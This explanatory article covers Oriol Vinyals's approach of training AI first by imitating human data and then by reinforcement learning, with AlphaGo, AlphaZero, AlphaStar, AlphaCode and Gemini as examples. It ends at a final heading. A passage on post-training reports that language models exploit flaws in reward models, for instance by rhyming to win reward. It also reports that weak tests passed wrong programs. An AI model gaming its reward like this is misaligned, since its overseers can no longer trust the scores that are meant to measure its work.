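# Oriol Vinyals on imitation learning from human data versus pure reinforcement learning

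## Learning from people and learning from scratch

An artificial intelligence system can learn a skill by copying people who already have it, or by trying things out and keeping what works. Researchers have long asked whether a system that learns by trial and error also needs human examples. Oriol Vinyals, a Spanish machine-learning researcher, has answered by having the system imitate people first and then improve by trial and error.

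Vinyals has followed that order in several large projects at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. According to the notes for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* episode, he co-led AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with David Silver. He was also an author of AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, and he co-led Gemini, Google's family of language models, until August 2026. He then left to found the company Discovery Loop with three colleagues, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup*. Silver has worked on both approaches, as he is also the first author of the papers that made the best-known case for doing without human examples.

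### What each method learns from

A small game illustrates the difference. Two players start with seven counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who can always leave a multiple of three is certain to win. With five counters left, for example, the right move is to take two. The opponent then has three counters and must leave one or two, which the first player takes to win.

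A policy is the part of a system that gives a probability to each possible next action. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. In the counter game, the situation is the number of counters left. With five left, the policy might give a probability of 0.8 to taking one and 0.2 to taking two.

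Imitation learning trains a system to predict what a person did next in recorded examples. Researchers also call it behaviour cloning, or supervised learning from demonstrations. The data pair each situation with the move a person made, and training raises the probability of that move. If the recorded players, faced with five counters, took one in 80% of games and two in the rest, a system that imitates them perfectly will choose those moves in the same proportions. It receives a correction at every move without having to play a game. But it also copies the players' common mistake, because training ignores the results of the recorded games. Its designers can give it better examples by keeping only the games of strong players, or of winners. Even then, it has little guidance in situations the recorded players never reached.

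Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the counter game, the system receives a reward only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then makes the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. One result is weak evidence about a move, since a player may blunder at five counters and still win because the opponent also blunders. But over thousands of games against a competent opponent, the blunder loses more often than it wins, and its probability falls. The system can therefore learn that taking two is right even if everyone in the records took one. It cannot learn things the reward does not measure, such as which openings people like.

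A reinforcement learning agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. If winning took twenty correct choices in a row, with two options each time, random play would succeed about once in a million attempts, and every failure would score the same. This is the exploration problem, the difficulty of finding any rewarded behaviour when nearly all random behaviour earns nothing.

Self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of the learner, eases that problem in a game like this one. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce some rewarded moves, and the opponent gets harder only as the learner gets better. Reinforcement learning that starts from random behaviour and uses no human examples is called learning from scratch, or tabula rasa learning.

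When a program is trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement, the second stage can undo the first. Scheller and colleagues trained a program on recordings of people playing Minecraft, where the task was to find a diamond and each tool made along the way earned points. Imitation brought the mean score to 16.2. Standard reinforcement learning, within the competition's limit of 8 million frames of play, then cut it to 2.9. The program met the early steps far more often than the late ones, so practice on the early steps overwrote what it had learned from the recordings about the rest. One remedy was a penalty for drifting from the program's own earlier policies and value estimates. Adding that penalty to an otherwise unchanged version raised its mean score from 15.7 to 37.5.

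Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tied AlphaStar to the imitation policy itself. They used a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy. In a common form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)}$$

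Here E[r] is the expected reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are five counters and play is perfect from then on, so that taking two earns +1 and taking one earns −1, and the human policy takes two 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy almost always takes two. With β at 1 it does so 65% of the time, and with β at 10 only 23%, slightly more often than the human policy. A policy's human prior is the tendency towards human-like actions that it gets from imitation. The penalty maintains this tendency during reinforcement learning, which preserves bad habits as well as good ones. With this form of the penalty, the best policy never makes a move to which the human policy gives zero probability, however good the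 move is, because the penalty would be infinite.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The case for learning without human data came from the board game Go. Chess programmers had long coded their knowledge of the game by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to get their knowledge from databases of games or, later, from self-play.

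*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used a policy network to select moves and a value network to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves from databases of games, refined it by reinforcement learning, and then trained the value network to predict the winner when the policy network played itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a search over future moves. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Another, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Vinyals later used the same order in AlphaStar, starting with imitation of human play and then using reinforcement learning.

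A year and a half later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped using human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with a single network with random weights. For every move it simulates 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. It then uses the number of visits to each move to calculate new move probabilities, which are usually much better than the network's own. The program plays full games against itself this way. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its evaluations towards the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

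This loop involves a kind of imitation, since the network learns to predict the moves of a stronger player, which is the same network with search added. Search raised the fully trained network's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap gives the higher-rated player a 75% chance of winning.

The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

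In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public account of the work, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's power to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design, and Silver and colleagues found that two design improvements were worth roughly 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm. However, it also started from human play, used handcrafted inputs, and judged positions partly with fast simulated games, so the 89–11 score reflects the combined effect of all three differences.

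For a more controlled test, the team trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from the online server KGS. This network predicted 60.4% of the human moves in a test set and at first played better than the self-taught program. Within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it, though it was still worse at predicting human moves. The team concluded that pure reinforcement learning needs "just a few more hours" than training on expert games and produces a far stronger player. But the human-trained network used no reinforcement learning, so the test left out the combination of imitation and reinforcement that Vinyals favours. AlphaGo Master comes closest to that combination in the paper.

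AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that nobody had known. But it was late to master ladders, the long capturing sequences that human beginners learn near the start.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. They also stopped rotating and reflecting each position, a technique specific to Go that had produced eight times as much data. AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi, Stockfish and Elmo, were recent computer world champions.

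| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | 91.2% of games won against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 61% of games won against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's training time in hours understates how much computation it used. Its self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so nine hours of chess amounts to about five years on one chip. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported 44 million training games for chess in an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. During those games, the program discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

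### What the games supply

A program that learns from scratch uses no human examples, but it still relies on human knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both list what the designers built in, chiefly perfect knowledge of the rules. The rules give the program a perfect simulator, because it can use them to determine which moves are legal and compute exactly what position follows each one. They also determine when a game is over and who has won, so the program gets an indisputable reward as soon as play ends, without anyone having to judge the result.

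AlphaGo Zero could examine 1,600 continuations before each move because it could calculate every resulting position without error, just as a player of the counter game can subtract two from five. Both players in Go also see the whole board, and Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games that have this property and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can also lose millions of games at no cost beyond the electricity and the chips. But there are no rules for calculating how readers will respond to an essay, and no final score that everyone accepts.

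### Three claims about human data

Vinyals's practice of starting from human examples fits three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim for human data is that a system that first imitates people reaches a given strength with less computing than one that starts at random. Testing this requires two systems that are otherwise identical, and a record of how much computing each used in training. A stronger claim is that human data is necessary in some domains, where learning from scratch fails to reach a useful level at all. Whether this is true depends on the domain, how often random behaviour earns a reward there, and whether the system can search. The strongest claim is that human data is necessary in every domain, including board games.

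A person can believe that human games speed up learning in Go and still deny that they are necessary. Calling human data necessary has to mean that learning fails without it on any amount of computing someone could pay for, because a random player with unlimited attempts would eventually find a win that takes twenty exact choices.

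## Why AlphaStar started from human games

StarCraft II is much harder than Go to learn from scratch. Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas to pay for buildings, more workers and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act continuously, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals and colleagues counted roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A ten-minute game takes thousands of these choices, and the result is known only at the end.

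DeepMind made two versions of AlphaStar. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post from January of that year, announced the first. That version played only Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map, and it could see everything visible on the map at once without moving a camera. It beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. A second post with the same main title, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), presented the final version in October. That version played all three races, saw the game through a camera view, and had a stricter limit on how fast it could act. Vinyals's interview remarks are about the January version, while the published ratings and most of the experiments are about the final one.

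### The exploration argument

In an April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals explained why AlphaStar started from human games. His team saw exploration as the main problem for an agent that didn't learn from human games first. AlphaZero could search ahead for good moves, but Vinyals thought StarCraft had too many possible actions for that.

Vinyals gave two reasons why random play makes no progress. First, almost anything a player does in the opening minutes is harmful, because the game sets the workers mining automatically and a random command pulls them away. Second, helpful moves require several correct actions in a row. To open a second base, for example, a player has to select a worker, send it to a good location, place the building, wait for it to finish and then move more workers there to mine. Even then, the new base only makes a win somewhat more likely, many minutes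 later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building a second base takes five correct actions and that a random player picks each one with a probability of 1 in 100. The player would get all five right once in 10 billion attempts. The most experienced agents in the January version played about 200 years of StarCraft, or roughly 10 million ten-minute games. With one attempt per game, such an agent would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever building a second base. If imitation raises the probability of each action to 1 in 2, the agent would succeed once in 32 attempts. That would give it over 300,000 second bases in the same 10 million games, enough to learn whether they help.

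Self-play eased the exploration problem in the counter game because every game had a winner. It probably helps less in StarCraft, where two random players would rarely destroy all of each other's buildings, so most of their games would end without a result to learn from.

Recorded human games, known as replays, contain behaviour that random play almost never produces. Blizzard Entertainment, the maker of StarCraft, had put a large archive of them online. Vinyals had worked on machine translation, and he thought predicting a player's next action from the game so far was the same kind of problem as predicting the next word of a translation. He called the replays "a precious resource" and said their release made him start to feel positive about the project.

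Vinyals's team had seen learning from scratch fail before AlphaStar. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained three kinds of neural network to play *StarCraft II* against the game's easiest built-in opponent, running each with 100 different settings. None of them learned to win a single game. When only the result earned a reward, the most successful agent avoided defeat by lifting its buildings into the air, out of reach, until the game timed out as a tie. A more frequent reward, based on the game's score for resources, units and buildings, didn't solve the problem. With it, most agents left the first workers mining and built nothing. Vinyals described the same difficulty two years later.

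Imitation did better in the same paper. A network trained on 800,000 replays built armies in the full game. It even produced more marines, a basic soldier, than the reinforcement learning agents did on a simplified map designed for practising marine production.

These were standard algorithms of the time, trained against one fixed opponent for 600 million steps, so their failure doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. An early version of AlphaStar beat the built-in opponents through self-play alone, using basic strategies.

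### Three uses of human games

The final version of AlphaStar used human games to initialise its agents, to restrain them during reinforcement learning, and to give them strategies to practise.

The team first trained a policy for each race to imitate players in 971,000 replays. These players had a matchmaking rating (MMR, Blizzard's measure of skill) above 3,500, which put them in the top 22%. The team then trained the policies further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss games, this step raised the win rate against the built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. Every agent began reinforcement learning as a copy of one of these imitation policies.

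The KL penalty then applied throughout reinforcement learning. It was meant to solve a second exploration problem, which arises after an agent has learned to play. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore makes aircraft rarer, long before the agent can become skilled enough to win with them. The penalty discourages the agent from abandoning things that people regularly do, so it keeps trying them.

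The third use was to give agents extra rewards for following a human player's strategy. Before a practice game, the system could draw a strategy from a human replay, recorded as the first 20 buildings and units the player made and everything they had built or researched by the end. The team scored the build order by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. An agent that skipped one building but otherwise copied the order would be at a distance of one. Each of these rewards was switched on with a probability of 25%, so agents also practised simply trying to win. In the matches against people, AlphaStar chose its own strategy.

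DeepMind trained the agents in a "league". In plain self-play, agents can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player that learns to beat rock with paper may forget what to do against scissors. The league therefore kept old versions as opponents. Alongside the three main agents, one for each race, it had nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 different players. The system periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation policy, which brought human play back into the league, and they searched for a new weakness from there.

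### What each use added

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data by training versions with some of them removed. They rated each version on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)/400}}$$

On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning 62% of games, compared with 75% on the scale used for AlphaGo Zero. The last column of the table applies the formula to the published ratings.

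| Version | Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | – | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 787 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 | 84 | 55% |
| With the KL penalty added | 1,400 | 380 | 72% |
| With human build orders added | 1,540 | 140 | 59% |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent, which scored 418 and would be expected to beat it in about two of every three games. An agent trained only by imitation was far stronger than both.

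Surprisingly, reinforcement learning that merely started from the imitation policy was hardly better than imitation alone. Most of the improvement over imitation came from the KL penalty, and human build orders added more. In his interview, Vinyals argued for a good starting point, but that was only part of what AlphaStar needed. The agents also had to stay close to human play while they trained, which fits the problem of the neglected aircraft better than the problem of the random beginner.

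The experiment was small, however, covering one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, with no exploiters in the league. Each run was limited to 10¹⁰ steps, a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual training speed, compared with 44 days for the full system. The agent without human data might have kept improving with more training. The choice of test opponents may also have favoured human-like versions, because all of them except the built-in bots were AlphaStar agents that had started from imitation.

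In its October post, DeepMind went further, saying that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of successful strategies developing, even with the league. The ablation supports only the narrower claim that human data made an enormous difference within a fixed and fairly small training budget. Prior knowledge can also take forms other than replays, such as the rewards that OpenAI Five's designers wrote by hand for the comparable game Dota 2.

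### Where imitation falls short

DeepMind also entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online ladder, where it played ordinary opponents. After imitation alone, it had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players. After the full 44 days of training, it reached 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, above 99.8% of ranked players. Blizzard's rating formula implies that a player with a lead as large as the fully trained version had over the imitation-only one would win more than 99.9% of games.

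The imitation policy was also much weaker than the players whose games it had trained on last, who were all rated above 6,200. Vinyals had noticed the same gap in the January version. Its designers labelled each replay with the player's rating so that they could later set the policy to play like someone rated 6,000. At that setting, it played at the level of a gold or perhaps platinum player, several leagues lower.

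Vinyals's explanation was that the policy had only learned what a person would click next and had no experience of winning and losing. Without that experience, he said, it can drift away from the play it learned. Small errors add up in a long game. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a situation unlike those in the replays. The chance of avoiding such situations for 1,000 actions is only 37%. Once in one, the policy has little to imitate and is likely to make further mistakes, whereas an agent that practises sees the consequences of its own errors.

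The later paper *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), with Vinyals as last author, tested how much more agents could learn from about 1.4 million human games without learning from games of their own. The best agents first learned to imitate the players and to predict who would win, then used those predictions to favour better actions. They won 90% of games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent.

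The results of human games therefore seem to hold useful information that plain imitation ignores, though the new agents also had an improved network, which may account for some of the gain. If Blizzard's formula applies here, a 90% win rate is worth about 730 rating points, roughly a third of the couple of thousand points that AlphaStar gained by playing after it had learned by imitation. Several more ambitious methods did worse than plain imitation, and some failed to win a single game against the weakest test opponent.

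How much the human prior helps also depends on how good the imitation is. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method at Tencent for one race and one map. They had 309,571 replays, and their system generated practice data at about one seventy-third of AlphaStar's speed. An agent trained to copy the replays as they were won 68% of its games against the Elite opponent, and giving more weight to rare but important actions raised this to 85%.

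Their imitation policy was still weaker than AlphaStar's. In several attempts at the next stage, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring. Han and colleagues concluded that constantly penalizing the agent for departing from a weak imitation policy was holding it back. They added a second penalty that tied the agent to its own version from about 12 hours earlier, so this reference point improved as the agent did. The agent then improved much faster. The finished system, which also had some handwritten rules and a more varied set of exploiters, won all 24 games against two Master league players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

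AlphaStar's large gain from the KL penalty may depend heavily on the quality of its imitation policy, and a team with poorer data shouldn't expect as large a gain. The Tencent project doesn't show whether human data is necessary, because the team never trained an agent without it.

### Human-like play

Starting from human games also affected how fast AlphaStar acted. Earlier StarCraft bots could issue as many as 40,000 actions a minute, while Vinyals said a very good professional makes 300 to 800. Such bots can win through speed alone, so their wins are little evidence of good strategy. In the interview, Vinyals said that imitation helped a great deal with this problem. The imitation policy acted at about the same rate as people and even copied their habit of clicking several times when once would do. But self-play rewards an agent for winning, which gives it no reason to stay slow. Vinyals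 said that once self-play began, there were "almost no guarantees" that the actions would not become faster or more precise.

The January version of AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either of the professionals it played, and DeepMind attributed this partly to its training on human replays. Yet its bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than theirs. The team had limited its action rate based on professional play, and Vinyals admitted that the limit was probably a bit too high.

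The team limited the final version to 22 actions in any five seconds. On the ladder, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, while the human averages ranged from 234 to 317. It could still select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues reported that it didn't seem to take advantage of this, which they attributed to the human prior. That explanation is plausible but untested, since their experiments with less human data measured only how strong the agents were.

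Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised the team, thought the final AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best players, but strategies and a style that were "entirely its own".

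## From game replays to code and text: AlphaCode and Gemini

In the April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals said that predicting a StarCraft player's next action "sounds exactly like machine translation". Both tasks depend on remembering what came before. In StarCraft, for example, an enemy worker that walked towards a corner two minutes ago may have built a base there. AlphaStar used the same types of neural network as translation programs, and Vinyals said the code was almost the same too.

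A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training it to predict text that people wrote is therefore imitation learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply, because most texts have no result comparable to a win or a loss. Computer programs are a partial exception, since anyone can run a program and check what it does.

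### How AlphaCode wrote programs

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, treated programming contests as another translation task. Vinyals was the paper's last author. In these contests, people read a problem in ordinary language, with a few example inputs and outputs, and write a program to solve it. A server then runs the program on hidden tests. AlphaCode "translates" the problem X into a program Y, one token at a time:

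$$p(Y\mid X)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid X,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one action, the next token yₜ, given the problem and the program so far.

Programming has a severe exploration problem. About 10³⁴⁰ different 200-character strings can be made from 50 symbols, and almost none of them are working programs. Changing one character can also break a correct solution. Li and colleagues therefore used two rounds of imitation to narrow the search.

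The AlphaCode team first pretrained the model on 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller and more specialised set of 13,328 contest problems with hundreds of human solutions to each. Most of the solutions were wrong, but the team kept them and labelled each one as correct or incorrect so that they could later ask the model for a correct one. AlphaStar's designers had labelled replays with the players' ratings for a similar purpose.

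For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, usually more than 99%. Thousands could still remain, but the team allowed only ten submissions.

To choose those ten, AlphaCode used a second model to generate more test inputs, then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggested that this worked because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in different ways. If 500 programs agree on every input and the others form groups of 20 or 30, the group of 500 is the most likely to be correct.

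The team simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests from December 2021 on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. No computer system had been competitive in such contests before. AlphaCode 2, a successor that used Gemini, was significantly better, according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025).

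### Selection is not learning

AlphaCode wrote a million programs and kept those that passed, but it didn't learn from this trial and error, because the filtering took place after training and left the model unchanged. Suppose AlphaCode writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts. A million attempts will produce about 100 correct programs, but each attempt at the next similar problem will still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Reinforcement learning would use those 100 successes to raise that chance.

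Improving through selection alone takes a lot of computation. AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0% of a set of test problems with 1,000 attempts at each, and 34.2% with a million.

Reinforcement learning did play a small part in AlphaCode's training. During fine-tuning the team used a method called GOLD, which they called "an offline RL algorithm". Offline means that the model learns from a fixed set of recorded examples and not from its own attempts, so it was never rewarded for writing a program that passed a test. Ordinary imitation trains the model to give some probability to every recorded solution, although a contestant needs only one that works. GOLD puts more weight on the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability and less on the others. With 100,000 attempts per problem, adding GOLD raised a smaller model's success rate from 20.2% to 21.5%.

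AlphaCode is therefore good evidence for the first half of Vinyals's order, imitation, and almost none for the second. Li and colleagues also measured how much the first round of imitation helped, again with a smaller model:

| Pretraining data | Problems solved with 1,000 attempts each | With 100,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Python code only | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| General text, including some code | 9.7% | 21.2% |
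| Code in all twelve languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

The model pretrained on the full set of code solved more problems in 1,000 attempts than the model without pretraining did in 100,000. But even the model without pretraining had learned from human solutions to contest problems. The comparison shows that more human data helps, but unlike AlphaStar's experiment, it did not include a model trained without human examples.

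Imitation also made the exploration problem manageable. On average, about 7 in every 1,000 programs from the largest model passed the example tests. Reinforcement learning could probably have worked with that success rate, whereas generating random characters would have produced no passing programs to reward.

### Passive observers

When Vinyals returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that imitation "on the internet scale" had given language models basic knowledge about the world, which he would have thought very far off three years earlier. But he also called the models "passive observers of the data". They learned from records of what others had done, and their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stopped changing once people began to use the models. A conversation affected only a working memory of about 2,000 words.

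Vinyals described DeepMind's new system Gato as "a massive imitation learning algorithm". Gato was a single network that could chat, play Atari video games and control robots. Its training data included text that people had written online and recordings of other DeepMind agents, each of which had learned a single task. Imitation therefore doesn't always require human examples, although some other system must first have learned the skill. Gato was not as good as the agents it imitated, just as AlphaStar's imitation policy was weaker than the players it copied. Vinyals thought a larger version might do better.

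In the same interview, Vinyals said it "feels very sad" that researchers kept training new models "from scratch" and throwing away the old weights. He wanted models to grow out of earlier ones, as species do. By "from scratch" he meant starting with random weights, as both AlphaZero and a language model trained on the whole internet do. He objected to wasting what a network has already learned, whether from people or from practice.

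### Gemini's two stages

By December 2024 Vinyals was co-leading Gemini, and he gave his clearest account of the two stages on Google DeepMind's podcast, presented by Hannah Fry. The description of the episode, *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024), equates pretraining with imitation learning and post-training with reinforcement learning. According to Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024), he told Fry that these two steps had hardly changed from AlphaGo to AlphaStar to current language models. He did not include AlphaZero, which skipped the first step.

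Vinyals used poetry as an example. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing, a model learns what poems on the internet are usually like but doesn't learn to prefer the good ones. In post-training, the model writes a whole poem and receives a score of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is mediocre, much as a game-playing agent receives a score for winning or losing. The aim is for the model to do better than the people it imitated.

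AlphaStar gained most of its strength after the imitation stage. In language models, however, Vinyals said the reinforcement learning stage was often relatively short, because developers had no reward as clean as the one in games.

### Why a poem is harder to score than a game

Fry asked whether language models could improve through self-play, as AlphaGo had. Vinyals said this was one of the main open challenges. A chess program can detect checkmate on its own, but even people disagree about which of two poems is better.

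Developers can collect people's preferences and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Vinyals suggested that such a model might be right 80% of the time. Suppose a language model writes 100 poems, of which 10 are good, and the reward model classifies 80% of the good poems and 80% of the bad ones correctly. It will reward 8 good poems and 18 bad ones. Training can still make progress, because a good poem is four times as likely as a bad one to earn the reward. Mistakes that follow a pattern are a more serious problem. If the reward model gives a high score to anything that rhymes, the language model can earn the reward every time by rhyming, and training no longer pushes it to write well.

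Vinyals said that models do exploit such weaknesses. Fry suggested adding another model as a final judge, but Vinyals replied that this judge would need training too, and the reliable judgments would have to come from experts. A training step might take three seconds and produce 10,000 answers, far more than experts could mark.

People would therefore still be part of the process even if the first stage used no human examples. In 2022, Vinyals made the same point about training a system to hold exciting conversations. There is no formula for excitement, he said, so "those labels must come from us". For open-ended text, human data provides both the examples to imitate and the standard for judging the results.

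Programs are easier to judge than poems, but tests can still pass incorrect ones. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed every test in an early version of their problem set and found that 62% were incorrect. An agent trained on those tests would often have earned a reward for a wrong answer. The team reduced the figure to 4% by adding tests and dropping problems that had too few. They made each new test by altering an existing input and checking that 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output, so the automatic reward still depended on programs written by people.

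Judging results was still a problem for Gemini in May 2026. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Vinyals said it had been surprisingly difficult to find measures that users agreed with and to keep test questions from leaking into the training data.

### The limits of human data

Vinyals also said on the 2024 podcast that pretraining is running out of human text, and that models improve more slowly once they have used it up. One remedy is to have models rewrite existing text. Vinyals doubted that a model could improve by simply rewriting the whole internet, because the new version would contain no new information. But he thought that current methods had not yet extracted all the information in the original, so rewriting might help a little.

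The supply of text would last longer if models learned more from it. In the May 2026 conversation, Vinyals's colleague Noam Shazeer estimated that people learn roughly a thousand times more efficiently than language models. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. Another colleague objected that evolution has in effect already pretrained people.

Vinyals was more hopeful about video. According to The Decoder, he told Fry that models could learn a lot of physics from it, "even if there are no words associated with the videos necessarily". Developers usually trained models on videos and images with written descriptions, which left out much of the available material.

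He still held this view in May 2026, when he spoke to the podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said that models had in a sense already absorbed the knowledge people have written down. He said images and video still contained much more, and he wasn't sure they had reached their "GPT moment", a breakthrough like the one in language. An ideal system would work out the law of gravity from videos, without reading about it. He called this an early research problem and was unsure whether it needed to be solved.

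Learning of this kind would differ from AlphaStar's imitation of replays. A video of a falling apple contains no human decision to copy, so a model that learned gravity from it would not be imitating people, even if a person had filmed the video.

For some skills, there is hardly any data to learn from. Vinyals gave the example of a robot picking up an object, which depends on how the object feels and how much force to use. He said that developers had no data on touch. One alternative is to let robots practise in a simulation generated by a video model, which would avoid the cost and delay of practising in the real world. The simulation would play a similar role to the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training, but it would only approximate the real world, and Vinyals considered it an open question how well the skills would transfer.

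### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of human examples only if it has enough tasks to practise on. The notes for Unsupervised Learning's May 2026 interview, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, summarise Vinyals's view that language models are "data-limited in a way that game-playing RL never was". AlphaZero could start another game of chess whenever it finished one, and it played 44 million. AlphaCode's developers had 13,328 training problems, and each new one would have needed a description and reliable tests.

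According to the same notes, Vinyals also thought that training on narrow subjects such as mathematics and programming transfers surprisingly well to other areas. If so, developers may not need a good reward for every task. They could train models on problems with easily checked answers and hope that the models also improve in subjects where answers are hard to check. But if this works only for tasks that resemble mathematics, developers would still need a way to score a poem.

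凤凰网 summarised his main goal for post-training as teaching models to learn new rules, adapt to new surroundings and improve with experience. He considered this closer to intelligence than a high score in any one subject. In 2024 he had described something similar to Fry, a language model that could teach itself StarCraft by watching videos, reading forums, playing the game and working on its weaknesses. After a few weeks, it might email its user to suggest a match. Such a model would still learn from people by reading their advice, as a human beginner does, but it would not need an archive of replays to imitate.

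The same summary listed continual learning from real experience as the most important ability that models still lacked. This extends his 2022 complaint about passive observers. Post-training lets a model learn from its own attempts, but the learning normally stops at release. Vinyals didn't necessarily want the weights to keep changing after that. According to the interview notes, he thought it more practical for a model to store what it learns in something like a file system, given how many people it has to serve.

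Vinyals's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the results. By December 2026 it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company is starting with machine-learning research and believes its approach will work for "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. A measurable outcome can serve as a reward, as a game's result does, although a medical experiment takes far longer than a game of chess.

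Vinyals had told Fry that he expected AI to surpass people first in fields with clear measures of success, and Discovery Loop's choice of problems fits that view. But four founders made the company's plan, so it doesn't establish what he thinks about human data. The company also intends to build on "frontier AI models", and the leading ones, including Gemini, were first trained to imitate human text.

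## Can reinforcement learning do without human data?

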